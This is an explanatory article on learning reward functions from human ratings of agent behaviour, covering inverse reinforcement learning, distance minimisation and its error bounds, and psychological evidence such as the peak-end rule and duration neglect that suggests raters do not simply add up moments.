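# Learning rewards from human ratings of behaviour, and the biases in those ratings

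## What a reward function is and how it can be learned from a person

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses evidence from a person to infer what that person wants an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, to do. The program produces a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good the person would consider it, and the agent then trains on those numbers. The person usually provides evidence by demonstrating the task or by watching the agent and rating its behaviour. Raters make both random and systematic errors, which can end up in the reward function.

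### A delivery robot

An example can introduce most of the vocabulary. A robot carrying a parcel from a depot to a customer's door can take a short path across two muddy squares or a long path across five dry, paved squares. The robot's *state* is the square it stands on. Its *actions* are the moves it can make, and it has a real choice only at the depot. A *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, such as "always take the dry path". The *dynamics* are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. Every move succeeds in this example, but if the wheels slipped in mud one time in five, a policy of taking the muddy path could produce different runs. A *trajectory* is the record of the states and actions in one run, in order.

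Suppose the robot's owner strongly dislikes mud and slightly dislikes delay. A reward function that matches her preferences gives −4 for each muddy square, −1 for each dry one and +10 for reaching the door. The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its *return*.

| Path | Rewards in order | Return | Return with discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, muddy | −4, −4, +10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Long, dry | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, +10 | 5 | 1.81 |

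The last column shows discounting, which multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step of delay. A parcel that arrives late then counts for less, and the dry path's lead shrinks from 3 points to 1.31. The sums below leave out discounting. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, so here it takes the dry path.

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. Reward learning starts with all of these except the reward function.

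### Why not write the numbers down?

The owner of this robot could write down her three numbers, but the rewards for most tasks are harder to specify. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that even putting a peg in a hole has a non-trivial reward function when the robot works from camera pixels. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as a task in which a person may find it hard to state exactly how to trade one aim against another. The Gradient's 2018 introduction, *Learning from humans*, gives the example of a designer having to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

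According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), designers in practice adjust the reward function by trial and error until the agent behaves acceptably, and this process is informal and error-prone. It also tests the reward function only in the situations the designer happens to try. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Its user, Alice, wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She corrects the reward function's weights until the program picks the right flight, a nonstop at $7. The program never wrongly picked an overnight flight during her trials, so she never thought to penalise one, and the next time it buys a cheap overnight ticket that she does not want.

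*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem with new types of terrain. The delivery robot can have this problem too. A designer who tests it in dry weather might assign −1 to every square and +10 to the door. The short path then has a return of 8 and the long one a return of 5, which is a sensible ranking in dry weather but not in rain.

### Inferring the reward from what a person does

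One alternative is to let the owner carry the parcel herself and ask which reward function would make her choices sensible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave this problem, *inverse reinforcement learning* or IRL, its standard form in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. People lapse, so much later work assumes only that a person is *noisily rational*: she chooses better options more often, with a probability that grows exponentially with their value. For a choice between paths the formula is

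P(path) = exp(β × return of that path) / sum over all paths of exp(β × return)

where β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best path. With returns of 5 and 2, she takes the dry path 50% of the time at β = 0, 82% at β = 0.5 and 95% at β = 1.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states the rule for single actions, replacing the return with the action's advantage, which is its expected return compared with that of the best action available. The two versions agree when there is only one choice to make. The version for whole trajectories goes back to Brian Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, and *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it. Mindermann and colleagues also apply the exponential rule to a designer who picks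 one reward function from a set of candidates, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the idea to people who push a robot away or switch it off.

To learn a reward, the program uses the formula in reverse, inferring the owner's reward from her choices. Suppose it has two hypotheses, that a muddy square takes 4 points off her reward or that it takes off 2. At β = 1, she would take the dry path 95% of the time under the first hypothesis but only 27% of the time under the second, where the muddy path returns 6. Seeing her take the dry path once therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 3.5. Seeing it three times multiplies them by about 44, so a program that began at even odds would give the first hypothesis a probability of 98%.

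That calculation looks tidy because it began with only two candidate reward functions. In general, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that Ng and Russell called degeneracy. The most extreme example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every path equally good and so makes whatever the owner does optimal. Formally, a policy is optimal exactly when the rewards satisfy a set of linear inequalities, each requiring some weighted sum of rewards to be at least zero, and rewards that are all zero always satisfy them.

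Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three causes of the ambiguity:

- A constant reward, of which zero is one case, makes all behaviour optimal.
- Changing the units or the zero point of a reward function leaves behaviour as it was.
- The behaviour on view may not test the difference between two reward functions that really do differ.

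Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, but the proof that adding a constant is also harmless applies to discounted tasks that never end. The delivery ends at the door, after three rewards on the short, muddy path and six on the long one. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes the returns −4 for the short path and −7 for the long one, so the muddy path wins.

The third cause is the serious one. If an owner always takes the dry path, two muddy squares must be worse for her than five dry ones. This shows only that her penalty for a muddy square is more than 2.5 points, so it could be 3 or 300.

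Noisy rationality removes only some of this ambiguity. It rules out the zero reward for an owner who consistently prefers one path, because a zero reward implies that she would choose each path equally often. In principle, the exact frequency of her lapses would even show how much she minds mud, provided that the program knew β. It usually has to guess β, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that even with β known and unlimited data, two kinds of change to the reward cannot be detected from her choices. In one of them, potential shaping, the reward function adds a bonus when she enters a square and subtracts it when she leaves, so the comparison between routes does not change. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping its average. If wheels slip one time in five, for example,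 a reward function could add 4 points for each slip and deduct 1 for each clean move without affecting the choice of path.

This ambiguity hardly matters if the aim is only to compute an optimal policy for the same two paths, since a penalty of 3 for mud and a penalty of 300 both send the robot along the dry one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits leads to the same outcome. But suppose that roadworks lengthen the dry path to 100 squares. A robot that has learned a penalty of 3 will now cross the mud, while one that has learned 300 will make the whole detour. Reward functions are attractive largely because they should carry over to new surroundings, so this is an important weakness in the method.

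The remedy is to watch the person in more than one setting. An owner who assigns mud a penalty of 4 takes a dry path of up to eight squares and crosses the mud when the dry path is longer, so an experimenter can narrow down the penalty by varying the path's length. Amin and Singh show that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically if the experimenter can choose the dynamics freely. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recover a noisily rational person's reward up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats such a constant as a matter of representation, with no practical consequence. All these results require the person's behaviour to follow the assumed rule, and people depart from it in systematic ways.

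### Inferring the reward from ratings

In the second arrangement, the owner stays at home, watches recordings of the robot and rates each trajectory on its own with a number or category. Kharyal and colleagues formalise the rating as a label from 0 to n − 1. With three classes, 0 might stand for "bad", 1 for "neutral" and 2 for "good". The program then looks for a reward function whose returns agree with the labels.

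In this setting, a demonstration is any trajectory shown to the rater. It need not be good or come from a human. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, stress that a rater can score a task she could not perform well herself, as a food critic scores a dish. The trajectories may come from the rater, the learning agent or somebody else. In their own tests, on terrain taken from a satellite image, Burchfiel and colleagues generated them with a policy that moved at random. Poor trajectories are useful because a rater can only give a low score to bad behaviour, such as a robot driving into mud, if she sees it.

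Burchfiel and colleagues note another difference from IRL. To interpret the owner's own walk, a program needs to know the dynamics she faced as well as the robot's. If she crosses the mud in high boots, her route is poor evidence of what she would want from a robot on small wheels. Her rating of the robot's run avoids this problem.

Ratings can also narrow down rewards that choices leave ambiguous. Suppose the owner scored each run at exactly its return, 2 for the muddy path and 5 for the dry one. A program that knew the delivery was worth 10 could solve 10 − 2m = 2 and find that the penalty for a muddy square is m = 4. The values 3 and 300, which both fitted her walking, do not fit her scores. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, exact returns determine the reward except for potential shaping that leaves every return unchanged and the rewards of transitions that the agent can never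 reach. The trick with slips and clean moves no longer works, because an exact score for a run containing a slip would reveal the extra points.

Ratings also differ from comparisons, in which the person picks the better of two trajectories. Kharyal and colleagues observe that a comparison yields a single bit of information, and that a person comparing two bad trajectories cannot report that both are bad. With a rating scale, the person can give both a low rating.

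### Noise and bias

All of this supposes that the ratings are right. Kharyal and colleagues prove their own guarantees on the assumption that raters sort trajectories into classes without error, which is a normal assumption for a proof and not a description of anybody. Real ratings contain two sorts of error. A simple way to write them is

rating = true value + bias + noise

where the noise differs from one rating to the next and averages zero, while the bias leans the same way each time.

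The dry run's true value is 5. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 100 independent ratings has a standard error of 1/√100, or 0.1, so it will usually fall between 4.8 and 5.2. With 10,000 ratings, the standard error falls to 0.01. But if a rater always deducts one point, her mean will settle near 4, and more ratings will only make that wrong estimate more precise. Adding raters helps if some are harsh and others lenient, so that their biases cancel, but not if they are all biased in the same direction.

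A uniform deduction does less harm than errors that depend on what the robot did, because the muddy run drops to 1 but the dry run still scores three points higher. A rater who finds long recordings tedious and takes four points off the dry run will score it at 1, below the 2 she gives the muddy run. A robot trained on her ratings will go through the mud, and having her rate more recordings will not correct this.

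Some researchers use "noise" more broadly than this. Burchfiel and colleagues, for instance, list "judging bias" alongside inconsistency and rounding as reasons why scores may be noisy. That usage is reasonable for bounding the worst possible error, but not for deciding whether to collect more ratings, because more ratings would reduce only some of those errors.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) tested how random and systematic errors in ratings affect a program that learns to predict people's ratings by combining the scores of several judges. The people were simulated, and the experimenters replaced a growing share of them with faulty raters. When the faulty raters added random variation of ±3 points, the program still explained over half of the variance in ratings with 30% of the raters faulty. When they scored consistently up to 2 points too high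 or too low, or squeezed their scores into a narrow part of the scale, the program explained less than 40% of the variance once half the raters were faulty. These figures come from different shares of faulty raters, so they do not measure the gap exactly, but the experimenters interpreted their results as showing that random error harmed the program's predictions less than systematic distortion did.

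*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a proposal for auditing the human judgements used to train language models, distinguishes random error in ratings from consistent bias. A model fitted to many judgements can often tolerate considerable random error. But if raters consistently favour some feature, the model is likely to learn to reward the feature itself, and a larger dataset does not reliably prevent this. Raters who work under the same conditions may share the bias, in which case adding more of them does not correct it.

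Whether a rating is biased, though, depends on what it measures. If ratings measure return, an owner who gives the muddy run a 2 and the dry run a 3 has made an error of two points, but if only the order of her ratings matters, she has made no error. She may also have been rating something else, such as whether the robot chose well given what it knew, or whether it did better than yesterday. Some researchers would rather trust the path she takes when she carries the parcel herself.

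## The view that a score measures total reward

The simplest answer to what a rating measures is return. The owner weighs up, however roughly, the good and bad in each step of a run and reports the total. On this view

score = return + error

and the program has to find the rewards that would produce the totals she reported. Burchfiel and colleagues defend this assumption as the natural counterpart of the one behind IRL, where a person's choices reveal her reward only if she is trying to maximise its sum. The assumption could be false. People may judge an episode largely by its most intense moment and its last one, as the peak-end rule has it.

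### The case for scores

*Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of teaching a robot to throw a basketball, which is easier to score than to demonstrate. A teacher can score a throw just by watching it, but to demonstrate one she has to guide the robot's arm by hand or steer it remotely, so she must be good both at throwing and at throwing with a robot.

For some tasks, there is nobody to imitate. *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2012) is about telephone systems that hold spoken conversations with customers. Such a system may have to choose between styles of speech when no human operator could be sure which is better. Demonstrations also take a lot of work to collect, because an operator has to stand in for the system and choose replies based on the same error-ridden transcripts that it would receive.

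Scores also make it possible to learn from bad behaviour. El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people find it hard to act badly on request, and even harder to act at random, so their demonstrations leave out much of the possible behaviour. Logs of systems already in use contain many failures, which an expert can score afterwards.

Judgements about mediocre behaviour carry information that the best behaviour doesn't. Mindermann and colleagues found evidence of this by simulating a designer who chose between reward functions offered by a program. One version of the program offered small sets of candidates, so the designer had to compare mediocre options. After as few as five choices, it did better in new surroundings than a version that offered every candidate at once.

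The program does not need a model of the demonstrator's dynamics, so a single dataset can also combine runs by people, old robots and new robots.

Finally, a score can convey more than the single bit of a comparison. Daniel and colleagues cite a 1956 review by the psychologist George Miller, who concluded that people judging something that varies in one respect convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits, enough to distinguish about 3 to 15 levels. Daniel and colleagues concede that people are better at relative judgements than absolute ones, so the extra information may come with extra error.

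### Dividing a score among the steps

A single score for a whole run doesn't show which parts of it were good. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin faced this problem with a system that books technicians for customers whose landlines have failed. Experts gave each recorded dialogue a score between −1 and 1. If the system received that score as one reward at the end, it would learn slowly, because the reward wouldn't show which replies had helped. Dialogues are hard to collect in large numbers, so the researchers wanted a reward for every turn.

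El Asri and colleagues proposed two algorithms. *Reward shaping* estimates how promising each stage of a dialogue is from the scores of the dialogues that passed through it, then rewards each turn by the change in promise. In the sum of these changes, the intermediate stages cancel, so the total depends only on the stage where the dialogue ended. They acknowledge that this works only if the final stage is a good indicator of the whole dialogue's quality. *Distance minimisation* searches directly for the turn rewards whose sums come closest to the experts' scores.

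They reported that the totals from both algorithms came close to the experts' scores. This is some evidence that a sum of turn rewards can reproduce expert scores for real dialogues, although a sum might also fit scores that experts reached in another way.

El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2013), in *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, tested whether rewards for each turn lead to better behaviour. They simulated 600 dialogues in which callers looked for a restaurant by location, price and type of food. In place of an expert they used a formula:

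- −3 for each item that the system left empty
- −0.75 for each item it got wrong
- +0.25 for each item it got right
- −0.015 for each turn

They then tested the trained systems on 200 new dialogues each. The system trained with reward shaping averaged 0.13, the one trained with distance minimisation 0.062, and the one that received only a final score 0.007. The two systems that received rewards for each turn had higher averages, but the 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.1 and overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that these rewards are better than a final score alone.

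### Distance minimisation step by step

Burchfiel and colleagues took up distance minimisation under the name DM-IRL and worked out how badly it can go wrong. It begins by describing each state with a list of numbers called *features*, such as how muddy a square is. It assumes that the reward for a state is a weighted sum of its features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ₁(s) is the value of the first feature in state s, and w₁ is the unknown number of points that the owner attaches to it. The return of a trajectory adds up these rewards, with a discount factor γ:

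return = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be taken outside the sum:

return = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + …

where ψ₁ is the discounted total of the first feature along the trajectory. The weights that turn feature totals into a return are therefore the same weights that turn the features of a single state into a reward. This is why scores for whole runs can reveal the value of individual steps. Each scored run supplies one equation, score = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + … + error, and the program picks the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. With k features it needs at least k runs whose feature totals are not simply combinations of one another.

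In the delivery robot example, the two features are the numbers of muddy and dry squares, and there is no discounting. Suppose there is also a mixed path with one muddy square and three dry ones. The owner's true rewards are still −4 for a muddy square and −1 for a dry one, but she scores the short path one point too high and the mixed path one point too low.

| Path | Muddy squares | Dry squares | True return | Her score | Return under the learned rewards |
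|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2.53 |
| Mixed | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.93 |
| Long, dry | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.44 |

The program knows that the delivery is worth 10 points, so it subtracts 10 from each score. If m is the reward for a muddy square and d the reward for a dry one, the three scores give

2m = −7, m + 3d = −8, 5d = −5

No pair of values satisfies all three. The first equation gives m = −3.5 and the last gives d = −1, but then m + 3d would be −6.5. The program therefore minimises

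(2m + 7)² + (m + 3d + 8)² + (5d + 5)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 5m + 3d = −22 and 3m + 34d = −49, so m = −3.73 and d = −1.11, which are close to the true rewards. The owner's scores ranked the short and mixed paths in the wrong order, but the learned rewards rank them correctly, because a penalty large enough to explain the mixed path's low score would not have fit her other two scores.

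### A limit on the damage

Burchfiel and colleagues prove a limit on how much a robot can lose by acting on rewards learned in this way. The limit uses two quantities:

- δ is the largest scoring error, meaning the biggest gap between any run's score and its true return.
- ε is the largest fitting error, meaning the biggest gap between any run's score and its return under the learned rewards.

If the rated runs meet a certain condition, the best policy under the learned rewards falls short of the truly best policy by at most 2(δ + ε).

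For any rated run, the learned return is within ε of the score and the score is within δ of the true return, so the learned return is within δ + ε of the true return. The same bound holds for any weighted average of rated runs, and therefore for the value of any policy whose expected feature totals are such an average. At worst, the learned rewards undervalue the best policy by δ + ε and overvalue the robot's choice by the same amount, so the true value of the robot's choice is at most 2(δ + ε) below that of the best policy.

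In the delivery example δ is 1 and ε is 0.93, so the limit is 3.86. The robot takes the dry path and loses nothing. The worst of the three paths is only 3 points below the best, so the guarantee would hold whichever path the robot took.

The condition is that the feature totals of the truly best policy and the robot's own policy both lie inside the *convex hull* of the rated runs. If each run is plotted as a point, with muddy squares on one axis and dry squares on the other, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Here it is a thin triangle. The five-square dry path is one of its corners, so the condition holds. If roadworks lengthen the dry path to 100 squares, its point lies far outside the triangle. The new path is equivalent to 20 copies of the five-square run, so the limit on the error in its value becomes 20 times as large, at 38.6 points. The actual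 error is about 11 points, because under the learned rewards the path loses 111 points instead of 100.

This condition is demanding because an average cannot exceed its largest member. If the best policy's totals are an average of rated runs, at least one of those runs must have a true return at least as high as the best policy's expected return. Bad runs are informative, but they can't satisfy the condition alone. The program can check whether its own policy lies inside the hull, but it can't identify the best policy without the rewards it is trying to learn.

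A robot might try to fill the gaps in the data by producing runs with the missing feature totals. Burchfiel and colleagues prove that finding a policy with specified totals is strongly NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

The limit holds for biased scores as well as noisy ones, because the proof doesn't assume that errors average to zero. But δ is the largest error among the scores, so collecting more scores cannot reduce it and may increase it. The program cannot measure δ because it doesn't know the true returns. It can measure ε, but a small ε is not reassuring.

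Suppose the owner gets bored with long recordings and so takes off an extra point for every dry square, but makes no random errors. She scores the short path 2, the mixed path 0 and the dry path 0. Rewards of −4 for mud and −2 for a dry square fit these scores perfectly, so ε is 0, while δ is 5. The robot now takes the muddy path and loses 3 points, which is within the limit of 10.

In 2016 El Asri and colleagues proved a limit on reward error that tightens with more data. They assumed that the rated runs are independent draws from one distribution and that the scoring errors average zero. With high probability, the average squared error in the learned rewards is then at most roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of scored runs. Doubling the number of runs halves this limit, and the limit on the squared loss in the value of the robot's policy shrinks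 at the same rate. The tedium-prone owner's scoring errors don't average zero, so of the two limits, only Burchfiel and colleagues' applies to her, and more scores won't tighten it.

### Tests with a simulated scorer

Burchfiel and colleagues tested DM-IRL on a satellite image, which they divided into 1,350 squares. They gave each square a reward by hand: 10 for road, 1 for grass, 0 for dirt, −5 for shrubs and −10 for trees, with intermediate values for mixtures. For each square, the program received five features, which estimated from the pixel colours how much of each terrain the square contained. A simulated scorer computed the true return of each run and then distorted it.

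In one test, the scorer rounded its scores to five levels. With 30 random runs, the program learned rewards whose best policy achieved more than 0.8 of the optimal value on average. In another test, the scorer multiplied each score by a random factor between 0 and 2, and nine runs were enough for the program to reach almost 0.8.

These fractions make performance look better than it was. To avoid negative values, Burchfiel and colleagues subtracted the lowest reward from every reward before calculating the fractions, so the rewards became 0 for trees, 11 for grass and 20 for road. On that scale, a robot that wandered over grass for ever would achieve at least 0.55 of the optimal value.

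In a harder test, the program had about 63,000 image features and no indication of which ones mattered. It used a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and after 30 accurately scored runs it achieved more than 88% of the optimal value. Random errors of up to an eighth of each score had little effect on performance, but larger errors reduced it noticeably.

Burchfiel and colleagues also tested the claim that the program doesn't need information about the demonstrator's dynamics. They trained it on the left half of the image with runs from three simulated demonstrators. One got permanently stuck when it entered trees, one had a 50% chance of escaping them at each attempt, and one had a 50% chance of moving in a random direction at every step. All three also chose a wrong turn a quarter of the time. The program had no information about these handicaps, but the rewards it learned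 worked well for guiding a robot with normal movement on the right half.

This supports the claim about dynamics, but no person scored any of the runs. The random factor averages 1, so its effects cancel over many scores. Rounding to five equal levels is a repeatable error, but it moves a score by no more than a tenth of the range and doesn't penalise any particular terrain. None of the tests included a scorer who consistently marked down one kind of run, so they provide no evidence about how human bias affects DM-IRL.

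El Asri and colleagues' 2016 comparison with IRL has the same limitation. They generated random decision problems with 100 states and simulated a scorer who gave whole-number scores on a scale of about 0 to 10, with random errors that had a standard deviation of 1. They varied how often the demonstrator chose the best action. With 300 runs, one IRL algorithm matched the score-based method only when the demonstrator acted optimally in about 60% of states, and another needed about 40%. With 500 runs, these figures rose to 80% and 55%. Scores were therefore most useful when the demonstrations were poor, provided the scoring errors were random.

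### Scores from people

Daniel and colleagues did use human ratings. Their robot hand learned to pick up a small cardboard box filled with metal bars, sensing only the forces at its fingertips. Their method assumes less than DM-IRL. It predicts the score of a whole attempt from a few features and doesn't divide the score among the steps, so the score doesn't have to be a sum over the steps.

For the predictions they used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model which assumes that similar attempts receive similar ratings. It predicts the rating of a new attempt from the ratings of attempts that resemble it, and its uncertainty grows as the resemblance weakens. The robot made 15 attempts at a time. After each batch, the program decided what to have rated:

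1. It picked the attempt with the best chance of beating the highest-rated one so far.
2. If the expert had already rated that attempt, it stopped until the next batch.
3. Otherwise it compared its uncertainty about the attempt with its estimate of the noise in the expert's ratings. It asked for a rating only if the uncertainty was more than three times as large, since a difference smaller than that could be mere noise.
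4. The robot repeated the attempt, the expert rated it between −1,000 and 1,000, and the program updated its predictions and began again.

In three trials of 150 attempts each, the robot learned to lift the box securely and keep it the right way round with only 6, 12 and 27 ratings respectively. A thumb joint failed during the third trial. The robot's performance dropped, the program requested more ratings, and the robot found a different grasp. For comparison, Daniel and colleagues wrote a reward function by hand that aimed for a certain total force. With it, the robot learned to lift the box but not to keep it the right way round. The reward function learned in the first trial also let the robot pick up a wooden pestle without further ratings.

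Fewer than 30 ratings per trial is impressively few, but *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015) states that the human experts who gave the ratings also wrote the paper. They had designed the method and knew what it needed from a rater. In another comparison in the paper, a simulated arm learned similarly from a human scorer and from a program that added random noise to the correct score. The arm's task was to reach a target, and the correct score depended only on how close it came, which leaves less room for bias than most things people rate.

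The Gaussian process assumes that rating errors average zero. If an expert consistently overrates one type of grasp, the model treats the excess as part of what she wants. Its uncertainty about such grasps falls as her ratings accumulate, so the rule for requesting ratings does not detect the bias.

The 2015 version of the rule estimates how much a further rating would change the robot's policy, and requests one only if the change would be large enough. In a simulated task of swinging a pendulum upright, it needed fewer than half as many ratings as the old rule and did slightly better. A real robot learned the same task in three trials with about eight ratings on average. The new rule reduces the expert's work but does not correct bias in the ratings.

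In 2016, El Asri and colleagues used ratings from users rather than experts. Their data were 1,734 dialogues in which people made appointments through a spoken dialogue system and then rated the conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers first fitted a model that predicted a rating from the number of turns, the number of times the speech recogniser rejected what the user said, the recogniser's confidence and how well the system had completed the task. The model treated the ratings as ordered categories, as Kharyal and colleagues' 2026 method does. The model then scored simulated dialogues, and the learning program learned its rewards from those scores rather than directly from the users' ratings.

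After 1,500 simulated dialogues, the new policy had a predicted rating of 8.45, compared with 8.27 for a hand-written policy. It used 4.8 turns instead of 6.5, but the measure of task completion, which reflected how well the appointment suited the user and the system, fell from 0.88 to 0.79. If users care about brevity that much, the new policy is better. But they may have rated long conversations lower out of irritation while caring more about getting a convenient appointment, in which case the program learned from their irritation rather than their preferences. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because its only measure of satisfaction was the model that had also supplied the training scores.

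## Whether people add up the moments of an episode

Distance minimisation can recover the value of a single step only if a person's score for a run is roughly a sum over its steps. Bewley and Lecue (2022) note in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* that the person must therefore judge each step independently, then add up those judgements accurately, weighting them equally. They make this assumption themselves, but admit that its advantage is mathematical convenience rather than well-evidenced psychological validity.

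Experiments with simulated raters cannot test whether people add up the moments of an episode. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, the simulated rater is programmed to add. It computes the discounted return of each segment, sorts the returns into ten bands of equal width and reports the band as a rating from 1 to 10. Kharyal and colleagues found that people, unlike simulated raters, often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns under the task's built-in reward function. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people have preferences which the built-in function leaves out, but it could also mean that people don't add. Psychologists have tested that possibility more directly, mostly with unpleasant experiences.

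### Judging another person's discomfort

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, use the example of a course of painful daily injections to argue for adding up the moments. Anyone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth has accepted that the total pain is the sum of the pain from each injection. A person could reject exact addition and still accept the weaker principle of *temporal monotonicity*, that an extra painful moment must make an episode worse and an extra pleasant one must make it better.

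Varey and Kahneman tested this in 1992. Their subjects read discomfort ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, that another person had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant episode, such as listening to loud drilling. The episodes lasted between 15 and 35 minutes. The subjects then judged how bad each episode had been overall. This closely resembles rating a trajectory, because the judge sees a step-by-step record of something that happened to somebody else and gives it a single number.

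In a reanalysis that Fredrickson and Kahneman report, the worst reading and the last one, weighted equally, accounted for 94% of the variance in these judgements. This pattern is called the *peak-end rule*. Adding the episode's duration accounted for only another 3%. They call this *duration neglect*, meaning that duration has little or no effect of its own on how people judge an episode afterwards.

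The subjects also violated temporal monotonicity. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although the longer series adds five more minutes of discomfort to the same first 15 minutes.

| Series | Sum | Mean of all readings | Mean of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

A person who added up the moments would have judged the longer series worse. The peak-end rule makes the longer series look better, but the table shows that taking the mean of all the readings does too, by a smaller margin.

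Fredrickson and Kahneman also found duration neglect in people's judgements of their own experiences. They showed 32 students short films without a plot, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier) and some unpleasant (an amputation). Each film had a short version and a version about three times as long that showed more of the same thing. The students moved a slider to show how they felt from moment to moment, and after each film they marked their overall pleasure or displeasure on a 100-millimetre line. The pleasant films' average rating was 49.7 for the short versions and 52.9 for the long ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

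A study of colonoscopies by Redelmeier and Kahneman comes closer to the position of someone rating a robot, because it included ratings by observers. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, and duration had no significant effect on patients' later ratings, which followed the worst and final moments. Critics have objected that most patients were under the influence of anaesthesia. But the doctor and the nurse also rated each patient's overall discomfort, without seeing the patient's reports, and their ratings showed the same pattern.

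### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether this way of judging would lead people to choose the worse of two experiences. In the short trial, 32 male students each kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the experimenter warmed the water to about 15 °C, which most of them still found unpleasant. Some students did the short trial first and others did the long one first.

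The students reported their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, average discomfort was almost the same in both trials, at 8.44 in the short one and 8.34 in the long one. It fell by an average of 2.65 points during the last 30 seconds of the long trial, so the long trial contained all the pain of the short trial plus another 30 seconds of milder pain.

The experimenter then asked which trial they wanted to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one. Anyone trying to minimise their pain would have chosen the short one. The peak-end rule also fits the differences between students. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 had felt little or no relief, so the two trials had similar peaks and ends for them. Six of them chose the short trial and five chose the long one.

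On average, the students correctly remembered the long trial as longer, but this had little to do with their choices. Their choices correlated 0.80 with their judgements of which trial caused more discomfort, but only 0.16 with their judgements of which trial lasted longer. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that duration neglect is a matter of attention, not memory. If they are right, a clock in the corner of a robot video won't be enough to make a rater take the video's length into account.

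### Peaks and ends, or plain averages

Later studies also found that people do not simply add up the moments, but they differ on what people do instead. In *Duration neglect by numbers*, Liersch and McKenzie (2009) repeated Varey and Kahneman's task with 113 students. The average judgements of students who saw lists of numbers closely matched the original averages (correlation 0.89). But when Liersch and McKenzie analysed each of these students separately, the mean of all the readings best described 59% of them, the mean of peak and end 19%, and the sum 5%. The group averages did not show this difference because both means predicted them almost equally well.

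Other students saw the same readings as bar charts with room for ten bars, and they rated longer episodes as clearly worse. Adding up the readings was now the most common strategy, at 37%. In a second experiment, Liersch and McKenzie cut each chart off where the episode ended, and the students went back to neglecting much of the duration. The students with fixed-width charts had apparently judged how much of the chart was full, which is equivalent to adding up the readings only when every chart has the same width. A designer could use fixed-width charts to help people rate robots, but drawing them requires a value for each step, and a program with those values could add them up itself.

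*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (2022), a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, found a correlation of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between the peak-end measure and people's overall evaluations of an episode. The effect of duration was close to zero. But the average across the whole episode predicted evaluations about as well as the peak-end measure did, and the two measures are hard to separate because an episode with a high average tends to have a high peak and a high end.

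Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues allowed for this overlap in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (2025). Their 1,889 participants in Germany and Poland reported their well-being several times a day for four weeks, giving 131,575 reports, and looked back on it afterwards. Peaks and ends influenced the retrospective judgements more than they would have if people were averaging, but the size of the difference depended on the wording of the question.

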